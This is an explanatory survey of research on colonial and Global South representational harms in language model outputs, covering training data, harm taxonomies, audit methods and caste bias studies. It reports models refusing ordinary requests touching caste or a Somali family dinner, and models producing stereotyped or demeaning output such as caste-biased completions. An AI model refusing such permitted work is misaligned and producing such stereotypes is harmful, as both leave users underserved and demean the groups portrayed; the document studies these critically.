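# Colonial and Global South Representational Harms in Large Language Model Outputs

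## Background: how language models describe people, and what colonial description was

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, and people now use such programs as a reference on countries, religions and strangers. Researchers call it representational harm when an answer demeans a social group or leaves it out, and they distinguish this from the harm of denying someone a loan or a job. Researchers who test these programs report that a large share of representational harm affects people from formerly colonised countries, and some trace the pattern to the way colonial powers described the people they ruled.

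In an invented example of what they mean, a user asks a model for two sentences about a teacher's morning, first in Lyon and then in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia. For Lyon the model writes: "Claire cycles to school, going over her notes on Zola at the traffic lights. She is still cross with a colleague about the new timetable." For Lusaka it writes: "Chanda walks the dusty road to her school, where eager children share a few worn books. They have little, but their smiles light up the room." Neither text contains an insult, and some Zambian schools really are short of books. But the first text includes what Claire teaches and why she is annoyed, while the second describes only Chanda's surroundings. One such pair proves nothing, since the next might show the reverse, but the difference starts to matter if it recurs over thousands of attempts.

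### How a model comes to say anything about Lusaka

Developers begin by collecting text, most of it from the web. They usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Common Crawl lists many of the best-known training datasets as derived from its archive, and it acknowledges that English takes up too much of it. The size of the excess depends on how it is measured. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the pages with its share of the world's speakers; the last column here divides the first figure by the second.

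| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Japanese and German are more overrepresented than English relative to their numbers of speakers. English dominates because it has many speakers and its share of the text is more than double its share of speakers. Representation also varies by region. In Common Crawl's own count for 2026, web addresses belonging to African countries make up 0.61% of the crawl, and those belonging to European countries make up 29.70%. Another 45% of the crawl is on .com and .net addresses, which don't identify a continent, so Africa's true share could be considerably higher.

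Whether the imbalance comes from the web or from the crawling depends on how much of the web is in English, which is disputed. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of all web pages. If that is right, Common Crawl picks up English at twice its real rate. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, but of websites, not pages. On that figure, the crawl seems to reproduce an imbalance already present on the web.

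Developers then filter the text, removing junk, duplicates and pages with words from a blocklist. Each rule can remove some kinds of writing more than others. One widely used filtered collection, the English part of Google's C4, is weighted heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Very little text in the smaller languages is left by this point. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a dataset of more than four billion documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents, while all African languages together, of which there are over 2,000, account for less than 0.5%.

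Language is only a rough guide to the sources a model has on a place, because a lot of writing about Africa or the Caribbean is in English. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which sorts training text by region, finds 66.5 million English documents for the Caribbean against 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. Some of those English documents will be by Jamaicans and Trinidadians, and some will be by cruise lines. The count does not separate them, although that distinction matters most for the question of who is describing whom.

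During training, the model reads the start of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. (It actually works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really came next would have had a higher probability, and repeats this over the whole collection. The procedure doesn't check whether the passage is true or fair. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 sentences about Zambian roads call them dusty. A well-trained model will give "dusty" a probability of about 0.6. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most likely word, it will then choose "dusty" every time. Most systems add some randomness, which reduces this effect, but any setting that favours likely words makes common associations more common than they were in the training text.

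*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers an extreme example of how source text can shape a model's outlook. It describes a model trained only on historical writing, almost 98% of which came from a Harvard Library collection weighted towards US publications. The paper says the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", which may include content that offends modern readers. Commercial models learn in the same way, but from far more varied material.

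Companies seldom disclose what their current models are trained on, but figures exist for older ones. English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training text and 90% of Llama 2's, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). For newer models that anyone can download, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having each model produce 100,000 random sequences and counting the languages. The output was strongly biased towards English. This method relies on the large assumption that random output mirrors the training data, though the paper does check it against Llama 2, whose mix is public.

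A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then have people or other programs compare its answers, and adjust it towards the preferred ones. Here the imbalance can come from the choice of topics, the people who write the examples, or whoever decides what "preferred" means. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* that AI companies outsource much of the hardest data work, such as screening out violent material, to poorer countries, while a handful of firms in rich countries keep control. So a worker in the Global South may well have handled the data without any say in the rules.

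Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured topics directly in *The Culture Funnel*, using an automatic tagger to find cultural content (food, holidays, customs, values) in public datasets from each stage of training. They found it in 65% of a multilingual pretraining sample, 12% of a set of instructions, 18% of a set for preference training and under 1% of a set for teaching reasoning, which is nearly all mathematics. The pretraining figure is inflated because the team drew equally from every language other than English, however small. They also tagged only the prompts in the later sets, and human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Mathematics does not explain the whole drop, though, because the share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% in the pretraining sample to 49% in the instructions.

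The same team ranked the places that this cultural content is about. The top 50 in the pretraining sample included only one African location and one South American location. India ranked first in both the pretraining sample and the instruction set, so a shortage of mentions is unlikely to explain any problems with how models describe it.

Nayeem and Rafiei studied a much narrower question across the whole training process: whether text uses American or British forms ("color" or "colour", "truck" or "lorry"). American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections they checked and in all 21 post-training datasets, where they made up 76% of cases. This shows a default that persists through every stage of training without anyone needing to choose it. It is not evidence of representational harm, because these differences in spelling and vocabulary don't portray anyone.

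All these shares measure the amount of text and are a poor guide to its content. A small amount of writing by Zambians might help a model portray Lusaka better than a large number of travel blogs would. Finding out how models portray people therefore requires reading their output.

### Global South and Global Majority

"Global South" means the mostly formerly colonised and poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The name is geographically inaccurate, since it includes India, which is wholly north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. A more serious objection is that the term groups China, Haiti and Chile together as if they had the same problems. Its defenders say it refers to a shared history of being subject to European power, not to latitude or income as such.

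Some researchers prefer "Global Majority" because most people live in these countries and the term does not define them by what they lack. Its boundaries are no clearer, however. Nguyen and colleagues define the Global Majority as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. This gives researchers a useful fixed list, but it includes Singapore and Qatar, which are among the richest countries in the world per head, and leaves out Mexico. Some British writers apply the term to people instead of countries, and include Black and Asian people in Britain. Two studies of "the Global Majority" may therefore cover different populations.

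Any list of countries also misses people who have no country of their own or who live as a minority in someone else's. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, reports a conversation in which GPT-4 was asked whose experience tends to disappear when people generalise about a region, and named Kurds, Yazidis, Bahá'ís and Berbers. A test that compares "a person from Turkey" with "a person from France" will not show how a model portrays Kurds. It will also miss the Sámi in Norway and Native Americans, who live in rich countries but whose peoples were also targets of colonial description. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) note in *'We can see a savage'* that colonial writers described Indigenous peoples of the Americas and of Europe's far north in much the same terms as Africans.

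### What colonial description was

The best-known account of those terms is *Orientalism* (1978), by the literary scholar Edward Said. One of his main sources is Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907 and believed that people in the East generally behaved and reasoned in a way "exactly opposite to the European". Said noticed that such descriptions also characterize the European who makes them. Calling the Oriental irrational and childlike implies, without argument, that the European is rational and grown-up.

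Said argued that European knowledge of the East justified colonial rule in advance, where others had seen only excuses made up afterwards. By his figures, direct European rule spread from about 35% of the earth's surface in 1815 to about 85% in 1914, and European study of the East grew alongside it. Scholars and officials wrote about the people of the East as people to correct or judge, the way a teacher writes about pupils or a court about defendants. Said also thought this body of knowledge limited what even gifted writers such as Flaubert could see or say. Some historians of Oriental studies reject the book as a history of their field and accuse Said of unfair readings. Whether or not they are right, the contrast between the childlike and the rational appears in Cromer's own prose.

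Colonial descriptions of Africa had their own version of this idea. Alenichev and colleagues recall that colonisers claimed mental growth there stopped in early childhood, so that adults remained "minors" in need of tutelage. The claim let colonisers justify making decisions for African adults, as a guardian does for a child.

Colonialism is rule over one people by another country, and its end can be dated. Spain lost most of its American colonies by the 1820s, and Britain left India in 1947. Spanish rulers had ranked people by their looks and their supposed level of culture, with Spaniards at the top, and after independence that ranking still shaped who did which work and whose knowledge counted. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called this the "coloniality of power". Coloniality means the hierarchies of people and knowledge that colonial rule set up and that outlast it. Said gives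 an example, although he does not use the word. Long after Cromer, and with no colonial office behind him, Henry Kissinger made the same pairing when he wrote that cultures which missed the Newtonian revolution still take the real world to be "almost completely internal to the observer".

One hypothesis is that old books, and newer texts that describe people the same way, carry the ranking into the training data, and language models learn it along with grammar. But a model that associates Malawi with poverty may be repeating recent economic statistics rather than a colonial trope. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare cases where the facts are equal and check whether the model's descriptions still differ.

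Shahid turned Said's argument into seven features to look for in a model's answers, including treating a whole region as one thing and describing its people as passive. Each feature is scored from 0 to 3. Across 280 conversations about the Middle East, GPT-4 averaged 1.73. Falcon3-7B, which a team in Abu Dhabi built and trained partly on Arabic text, did worse, at 2.18. One would expect this if the training text matters more than where the developer is based. But the evidence is weak, because Falcon3-7B is also a small model, another language model did all the scoring, and no independent human coders checked it.

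### Two kinds of audit

Most of the evidence about how models portray people comes from audits, in which researchers send a model many controlled prompts and analyse the answers without examining the model's internals. A forced-choice prompt asks a question, such as which of two countries has more honest people, and requires the model to pick one of the given options without explaining or refusing. The answers are easy to count, but small changes to the prompt can alter them. Shahid cites studies of survey-style tests in which just reordering the options changed the result.

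In open-ended generation, the researcher asks for a text such as a story and leaves the details to the model, as in the example of the two teachers. Nguyen and colleagues favour this method because it is closer to how people use the models and because fill-in-the-blank tests fail to predict the biases that appear in stories. However, researchers must still decide what in a story counts as harm.

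## When a portrayal counts as a representational harm

Most researchers who decide whether a portrayal counts as a representational harm start from the distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in 2017 between representational harm and "allocative" harm, the unfair denial of resources or opportunities. Representational harm, in their sense, includes demeaning a group, leaving it out, or showing it less favourably than others. Crawford presented the distinction at a large machine-learning conference the same year. According to Gizmodo, she said that the field usually used "bias" to mean errors of estimation or sampling, and talked less about what biased systems do to different populations.

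Researchers began to discuss representational harms more, but often vaguely. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. About a sixth gave a vague reason for the work or none, and about a third gave no moral reason, often citing accuracy instead. Thirty papers mentioned the denial of resources as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce that harm. A typical paper of this kind warned that stereotypes would affect the screening of job applicants, but measured only the stereotypes. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Researchers could then justify a study of stereotypes without appealing to job losses that nobody has measured.

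### Six types, and what they leave out

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, found 14 kinds of representational harm, and merged them into six. Nguyen and colleagues used the same six in their study of nationality. The examples below are invented.

| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Ties fixed traits to members of a group | Stories in which nearly every Nigerian businessman is a fraudster |
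| Demeaning | Casts a group as lower in status and less worthy of respect | A story in which Haitian doctors wait for a foreign volunteer to instruct them |
| Erasing | Leaves out a group or things bound up with it | A history of mathematics with nothing on India or the Arab world |
| Alienating | Ignores that group membership matters to an event | A summary of the 1919 Amritsar massacre that mentions neither Indians nor British rule |
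| Denying self-identification | Assigns people to a group without their say | A reply that calls a user Turkish after she has said she is Kurdish |
| Reifying categories | Treats the boundaries of a group as natural and fixed | An answer that presents Hutu and Tutsi as two biological races |

The list is not settled. The 2022 review took its labels from an early version of a study of image-tagging software. The final version, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), treats alienation as part of erasure. It also counts denied self-identification as a harm to the individual, which can go on to damage the group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) keeps only stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. A worse problem for this topic is that the 2022 review drew on academic literature that,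 it says, mostly reflects Eurocentric worldviews. It could therefore have missed complaints that are common in Lusaka but rare in computing journals.

All these lists exclude some things that people also call bias. If a model gives the wrong year for Zambia's independence, it has made a factual error, but the error doesn't lower Zambians' standing. If it answers questions less well in Bemba, a Zambian language, than in English, Bemba speakers get worse service, even when everything it writes about them is respectful. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* classifies this as a "quality-of-service" harm and cites speech-recognition software that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Denial of resources is also a separate harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine a loan applicant who gets the loan even though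 an algorithm labels her a credit risk. The label may still lead her to think less of herself.

### Is the portrayal itself the wrong?

The case against a model's output has three steps:

1. The model portrays group G in way W.
2. Portraying G in way W sustains an unjust hierarchy or wrongs G's members.
3. So the output harms G.

The argument that the invented story about Chanda, the teacher in Lusaka, harms Zambians has two premises. The first is that the model portrays Zambians as poor but cheerful. The second is that this portrayal either sustains an old ranking of peoples or insults Zambians. An audit of enough stories can establish the first premise but not the second, and researchers disagree about the second.

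Corvi and colleagues use the philosopher J. L. Austin's speech act theory, which separates the words of an utterance, what the speaker does by saying them, and what happens as a result. The words "Can you pass the salt?" ask about an ability, but the speaker is making a request, and the result may be that the listener passes the salt. They class stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does with words, and the harm as a result, in which a harmful hierarchy becomes more entrenched. In their view this happens as soon as the model produces the text, because reproducing the hierarchy in words already entrenches it further. Changes in what readers believe or feel may come at the same moment or later.

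This makes the second step easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. If a user closes the window before reading the story about Chanda, the story still counts as entrenching the ranking of peoples. It's hard to say what the story has changed, and no experiment could detect the change. A defender might reply that a hierarchy exists only because people keep expressing it, so each expression is part of the hierarchy. That is plausible for a newspaper or a schoolbook, which people read and know that others read, but much less so for a private text that nobody has seen.

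Chien and Danks argue that an output does representational harm when it changes someone's thoughts or feelings in a way that can hurt a person, for instance by making a pupil consider fewer careers or feel more stress. They treat discriminatory behaviour as evidence of such changes, not as the harm itself. They point out that psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these states, although few users would fill one in after every chat. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) also includes an effect on people's beliefs and attitudes in its definition. A drawback of this approach is that it counts a slur as harmless if every reader shrugs it off. Many people would say that the slur still wrongs the group, just as a racist insult wrongs a person who laughs at it.

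An insult between people is wrong partly because of the contempt behind it, and it is doubtful that a language model has any. Someone who thinks a portrayal is wrong in itself must therefore base that judgment on either the public meaning of the words or the conduct of a company that could have prevented them and didn't. Both positions are defensible, but they are moral arguments that an audit or experiment cannot settle. Researchers can, however, test on readers whether portrayals sustain a hierarchy, at least if "sustain" means changing how someone thinks or acts.

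### What happened to people who saw stereotyped output

*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) showed 600 people mock photo search results that contained mistakes. Some participants saw pictures of women in which the software had wrongly detected an oven, a mistake that fits a stereotype. Others saw the same mistake on pictures of men, or a neutral mistake, such as a bowl, on pictures of women. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs and attitudes about women and asked them to tag and caption new images. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups.

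In a second experiment, with 100 participants, women rated stereotypical mistakes about one point more harmful to themselves than neutral mistakes on a scale from 0 to 9, while men showed no clear difference. In a third experiment, with 300 participants, the gap was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the "experiential" harm they found from "pragmatic" harm to beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, which they did not find.

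*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect on judgement. In four experiments, 782 people formed first impressions of others with the help of character recommendations based on GPT-3.5's descriptions. Recommendations that used gender-stereotyped traits made these impressions significantly more stereotyped, and recommendations that went against the stereotype reversed the participants' initial bias. The results probably differ because these participants received advice about the person they were judging, whereas the mistaken ovens were incidental. A bedtime story set in Lusaka seems more like the ovens, but a model's summary of a Zambian's job application would be more like the recommendations.

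Readers may not discount a statement even when they are told it might come from AI. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that telling participants this about statements on gender had no significant influence on them overall, although there were some signs of resistance to AI-generated statements.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) for the possibility that generated stories hurt pupils who read them. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues analysed 150,000 classroom stories from five models but did not test any readers. They inferred the possible effects from older psychology research, mainly on "stereotype threat", the idea that people perform worse when they expect others to judge them by a stereotype. In one older experiment, Asian-American women did better on a maths test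 after reading text that reminded them of being Asian, and worse after text that reminded them of being women. Larger replications of stereotype threat have since tended to find weaker effects, and some have found none.

All the experiments with AI output described here concern gender. None tested whether reading about dusty roads and smiling children changes what a Canadian thinks of Zambians, or what a Zambian thinks of herself. So far, the effect on readers of portrayals of formerly colonised peoples is only inferred by analogy.

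### One story and a thousand stories

Most experiments also test brief exposure to a few outputs, and this may be the wrong test. Suppose a thousand users each ask a model for a story about two pupils, one from Ghana and one from Canada, in which one helps the other with science. The Canadian is the helper in 940 stories and the Ghanaian in 60. Any one of the 940 may be warm and well written, and Canadians do sometimes help Ghanaians with science. A model equally likely to make either pupil the helper would still have produced roughly 500 stories with the same plot, give or take 30, and nothing in the content of any one of the 940 makes it worse than those.

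The problem is the proportion of stories in which the helper is Canadian, which a user cannot see from a single story. A teacher who asks for ten stories has a 54% chance of getting a Canadian helper in all ten, compared with about one in a thousand from an unbiased model. She might begin to wonder why, but most users will never compare stories.

The effects can add up in the same way. Suppose each story with a Canadian helper makes its reader 0.1 percentage points less likely to recommend a Ghanaian pupil for an advanced class, and each story with a Ghanaian helper makes its reader 0.1 points more likely to. If a million readers each see one story and then make one such decision, an even split of stories has no net effect. If 94% of the stories have a Canadian helper and 6% have a Ghanaian one, Ghanaian pupils receive 880 fewer recommendations. Chien and Danks make the same point about job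 applications, where an effect too small to matter for one person may call for action when added up over a group.

An ordinary experiment would not detect an effect of that size. With about 200 people in each group, as in the photo-search study, a gap on a yes-or-no question typically has to be around ten percentage points to be statistically significant, which is a hundred times the effect supposed here. So the failure to find changed beliefs is compatible with a real harm at scale, but equally with no harm, because the 0.1 is invented and nobody has measured the true figure.

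Lopsided proportions do occur in real output. In the classroom stories that Vassel and colleagues analysed, Maria was the struggling pupil in about 93% of the stories that included her, while Sarah was in a subordinate role less than a quarter of the time. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy deals with single occurrences and would need adapting for distributions. This is a serious gap, because a filter that checked the Ghanaian and Canadian stories one at a time would rightly pass all 940.

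A complaint about proportions also needs a baseline, which is a claim about what the proportions should be. An even split is a sensible baseline for the two pupils, since the request gave no reason to favour either. It would be the wrong baseline for stories about household income in Ghana and Canada, because a model that made both countries equally rich would misinform its users. Katzman and colleagues note that forcing the portrayals of different groups to match can itself be a form of erasure, because it denies that belonging to a group affects how people live.

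### Hard cases

Malawi is one of the poorest countries in the world, and stating this in answer to a question about incomes there wrongs nobody. Chien and Danks defend a similar statement, that less-educated people are less creditworthy. They argue that it may accurately describe the economy and help in designing fairer policy, and that a lender that ignored it might give people loans without the support they need. The Malawian case is different if a model also brings up poverty whenever users ask about Malawian poetry but keeps to poetry when they ask about Swiss poetry, even though each answer is still true. Katzman and colleagues give the parallel example of image software that tends to tag men by profession and women by looks. Even when every tag is correct, the pattern suggests that looks are what matters about women.

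A user who asks which stereotypes Victorian cartoonists used about the Irish needs to see the stereotypes in the answer. Speech act theory handles this case well because it distinguishes reporting a belief, as the model does here, from asserting it in the same words. A test that only searches for offensive words would treat both alike. A request for a new joke based on the stereotype is harder to judge. The user shares the blame for the result, but the model is now using the stereotype rather than just reporting it.

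Flattery can also stereotype people. The demeaning patterns that Corvi and colleagues list include calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity". The invented model's description of children in Lusaka whose smiles light up the room is similar. Such praise reduces people to one trait, and it can distract the reader from asking why the school has so few books. But if harm requires a bad effect on someone's mind, it is less clear that flattering stereotypes are harmful. The Asian-American women who did better at maths after a reminder that they were Asian seem to have benefited from a stereotype, at least during the test.

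Suppose a student asks for a summary of Lord Cromer's views on Egyptians. A faithful summary has to include his belief that they could not reason as Europeans do. The model must attribute this belief to Cromer wherever a reader could lose track of whose it is, because writing "Egyptians reasoned badly" without "Cromer believed that" repeats the claim as fact. If the model softens the summary and writes that Cromer "discussed cultural differences", it misleads the student and hides how a colonial ruler justified his power. Katzman and colleagues object for a similar reason to software that tags a picture of marching suffragists with "people", "walking" and "street".

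Members of the portrayed group sometimes disagree with one another. When Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans about 80 everyday objects, more than half of those asked agreed on a gender stereotype for only 13 of the objects, and people who agreed on a stereotype gave different reasons for it. Reports of harm can also come from prejudice. Men in the same research tended to find it more harmful when software wrongly detected items such as lipstick on a man than on a woman. The researchers suggest that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain this, and would give such complaints less weight. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which complaints count and justify the decision.

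Some people want the portrayals that others object to. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a lasting character, here with a racial identity. Users liked these characters for a sense of belonging to a group or for an outsider's perspective, but the accompanying audit found stereotypes in them, most consistently the submissive Asian. In Zambia, a head teacher raising money for books might welcome the story about Chanda, while a software engineer in Lusaka might find it insulting. Averaging their ratings would describe neither opinion, so it is better for a study to report the disagreement and who holds each view.

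A model can cause representational harm by refusing to answer, though refusing to write an insult is justified. Suppose a model describes a typical family dinner in Italy but declines to describe one in Somalia because it might generalise. Somalis are then left out of an ordinary kind of answer, and the user gets worse service. Katzman and colleagues describe something similar at the social network Tumblr, whose ban on adult content also removed posts from queer communities. A developer who counted only offensive sentences would record such refusals as successes. One refusal might be a fluke, so an auditor would have to compare refusal rates across many countries.

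## Stereotypes about nationality, ethnicity and caste

A language model stereotypes a group when it associates that group with a trait more strongly than it associates comparable groups with the same trait. If a third of a model's Zambian characters are farmers, this is a stereotype about Zambians only if farmers are rarer among its Kenyan, Peruvian or French characters. Otherwise, the model may just write a lot of stories about farms. Under this definition, a stereotype doesn't have to be false. The result also depends on which groups the researcher considers comparable, because an association that looks strong compared with French characters may disappear compared with Malawian ones.

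### How researchers measure stereotypes

One method of measuring stereotypes uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group, such as "The Zambian clerk was lazy" and "The French clerk was lazy". The best-known collection, CrowS-Pairs (2020), has about 1,500 pairs written by crowd workers in the United States. Researchers compare the probabilities of only the words that the two sentences share, because "French" is a more common word than "Zambian" and could by itself make the French sentence more probable. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 in the Zambian sentence and 0.01 in the French one, the model leans towards the stereotype on this pair. An unbiased model should do so on about half the pairs. Companies often don't release these probabilities, so researchers who test commercial chatbots usually have them choose a sentence or fill in a blank instead.

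Another method uses questions that can't be answered from the text given. BBQ (2022), the standard set, contains short scenes like this one: "A Zambian and a Frenchman were waiting at the bank. Which of them had forged a cheque?" The correct answer is "unknown". Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with 80 unknowns, 15 stereotyped guesses and 5 guesses that go against the stereotype. BBQ's score for ambiguous questions is the number of stereotyped guesses minus the number that go against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions: (15 − 5) / 100 = 0.10. A score of 1 would mean a stereotyped guess every time. The researcher then adds a sentence that gives the answer, to see whether the model still follows the stereotype.

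A model can do well on BBQ by learning to answer "unknown" to anything that resembles a BBQ question. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues note in *StereoTales* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 gets 99.7% right, but they found stereotypes in its stories. They add that many popular test sets contain unclear or unrealistic items, and that nearly every set tests whether a model recognises a stereotype its designers already had in mind.

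Counting traits in free text avoids that limit. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about people from each of ten countries, and 120 of the 1,000 main characters are farmers. Among the Zambians, 36 of 100 are. The ratio of the two shares, which Le Jeune and colleagues call the lift, is 36% / 12% = 3. In symbols, for a group *a* and a trait *b*:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

A statistical test then checks whether chance could explain the gap.

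Lift is easy to misread. Farming employs a larger share of people in Zambia than in France, so a lift of 3 for farming among Zambian characters doesn't show that the model exaggerates. Rare traits can also produce a high lift. If 3 of the 100 Zambian characters can't read, against 5 of all 1,000 characters, the lift is 6, even though 97 of the Zambians can read. A trait that more than half of all characters have can't reach a lift of 2, however unevenly the model distributes it.

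### What tests built around the United States miss

CrowS-Pairs and BBQ cover categories that matter in the United States, chiefly race, gender, religion, age and disability. A test that swaps typically white and typically Black American names can't detect caste, which Indians often infer from a surname. A test that treats Muslims as one minority is no use for Pakistan, where the tension is often between Sunnis and Shias or Ahmadis. Kenyans joke that the Kikuyu love money, but an auditor who only writes "a Kenyan" in prompts won't trigger that stereotype. American lists of offensive words also tend to lack colonial slurs such as "coolie", which British planters used for indentured labourers from India and which is still an insult in parts of the Caribbean and South Africa.

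Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by collecting stereotypes elsewhere. Jha and colleagues built SeeGULL in 2023 by having language models propose stereotypes about people from 178 countries and then asking raters in different regions which ones they knew. This method is inexpensive, but it can find only stereotypes that models already produce. Dev and colleagues built SPICE by surveying people in India, which added more than a thousand stereotypes to those on record. SHADES (2025) contains over 300 stereotypes from 37 regions, which speakers of 16 languages translated and checked.

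Collections from Africa and Latin America are newer. AfriStereo (2025) started from 1,163 stereotypes that people in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria supplied, and nine of the eleven models in its first test significantly preferred the stereotyped sentence. HESEIA (2025) came out of a training course for 370 Latin American teachers, who worked with their pupils to write sentences about the groups and school subjects they knew. It contains more stereotypes that models fail to recognise than earlier collections do, as one would expect if developers mostly train models to avoid stereotypes they themselves have heard of.

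Singapore's government had people from the region try to provoke biased answers from four models. The Straits Times reports that reviewers confirmed more than half of 5,313 answers as biased. Because participants deliberately sought biased answers, that share is weak evidence of how often bias appears in ordinary use. The results show that people who know the local stereotypes can quickly find them in models, including Sea-Lion, which a Singaporean team built for the region.

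### Caste

Caste divides many South Asian communities into hereditary groups, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, whom others long treated as "untouchable", at the bottom. Caste is much older than British rule, though many historians think colonial censuses made it more rigid. Colonialism can therefore explain at most part of a model's bias against Dalits.

The simplest tests of caste bias use sentences with the group left blank. In Indian-BhED (2023), Khandelwal and colleagues used sentences about caste and religion and found that GPT-2, a larger version of GPT-2, and GPT-3.5 preferred the stereotyped caste in 63% to 79% of cases. They found less bias on the race and gender items that Western researchers usually test. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) gives an example in which a model completed a sentence about unclean work with "Chamar", a Dalit caste that others associate with leatherwork. DeepSeek V3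 leaned towards the dominant Brahmin and Bania castes and underrepresented Chamars and Valmikis.

In a 2025 investigation of OpenAI's products for MIT Technology Review, Nilesh Christopher gave GPT-5 a similar fill-in test and reported that it chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of 105 sentences. According to Khanna's summary in *AI Accidentally Made a Toxin*, ChatGPT and the video generator Sora associated higher castes with intelligence and purity, and Dalits with menial work or impurity. Three of Sora's first ten images for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals, a detail that *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think* repeats. Ten images is a small sample and the prompt is odd, but it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for that result.

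*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) asks 11 models ambiguous questions that hint at a person's group through characteristics, whereas fill-in sentences name a caste or ask for one. Among models with downloadable weights (open models), caste had the highest average score of any dimension, at 0.60. On BBQ's formula, that would mean 60 more stereotyped guesses than opposite ones per 100 questions. No closed commercial model exceeded 0.25 on any dimension, and on caste Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. When the passage supplied the answer, the open models' caste scores dropped to between 0.03 and 0.14, so they mostly followed the facts. Several models scored near zero on gender bias, which developers have worked on for years.

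Low scores can be misleading too. *IndiCASA* (2025) compares models on stereotypes from India, with higher scores being worse. Gemma-3 1B scored 17.1 on caste and Phi-3.5-mini scored 32.5, but Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion at all, and a refusal can itself leave a group out.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, because the rituals at these events reveal caste and religion. It compared the characters with census figures and found that dominant groups were heavily overrepresented. Asking for "another" or "a different" story did not reliably correct this. Comparison with the census is better than lift for judging who gets left out, though census data on caste are patchy.

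Models may also give characters from lower castes a different kind of success. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini wrote about an Indian entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble, whose surname is common among Dalits in western India. Gemini gave her a sustainable packaging company that offers leadership roles to marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, which suggests a Brahmin, the entrepreneur ran a venture-backed health-technology firm and appeared on several "30 Under 30" lists. A single pair can't show how often this difference occurs. It also isn't obvious how a model should write about Dalit founders. Grok tended to keep Dalit surnames and treat experience of caste as expertise, which some Dalit founders would welcome and others would find tiresome.

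*Sima AIunty* (2026) reports that models asked to rate possible marriages favoured matches within the same caste. The prompt told each model to judge as a person of a given caste from a traditional family. A model that plays this role well will reproduce such a family's prejudice, so role-playing could explain the preference. The researchers therefore added an instruction to ignore caste and decline biased viewpoints. Llama's preference for same-caste matches shrank, but the model still ranked other pairings by how close the two castes were. This counts against the role-playing explanation, although the model had received conflicting instructions.

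### StereoTales: 23 models in ten languages

Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI testing company Giskard, ran the largest of the free-text studies. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding faults, but the team published the stories and the code. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 attributes, such as a low income or an origin in Southern Asia, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. These combinations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in all. Native speakers translated the prompts. Three other models then labeled each story with the character's remaining attributes, such as education and religion.

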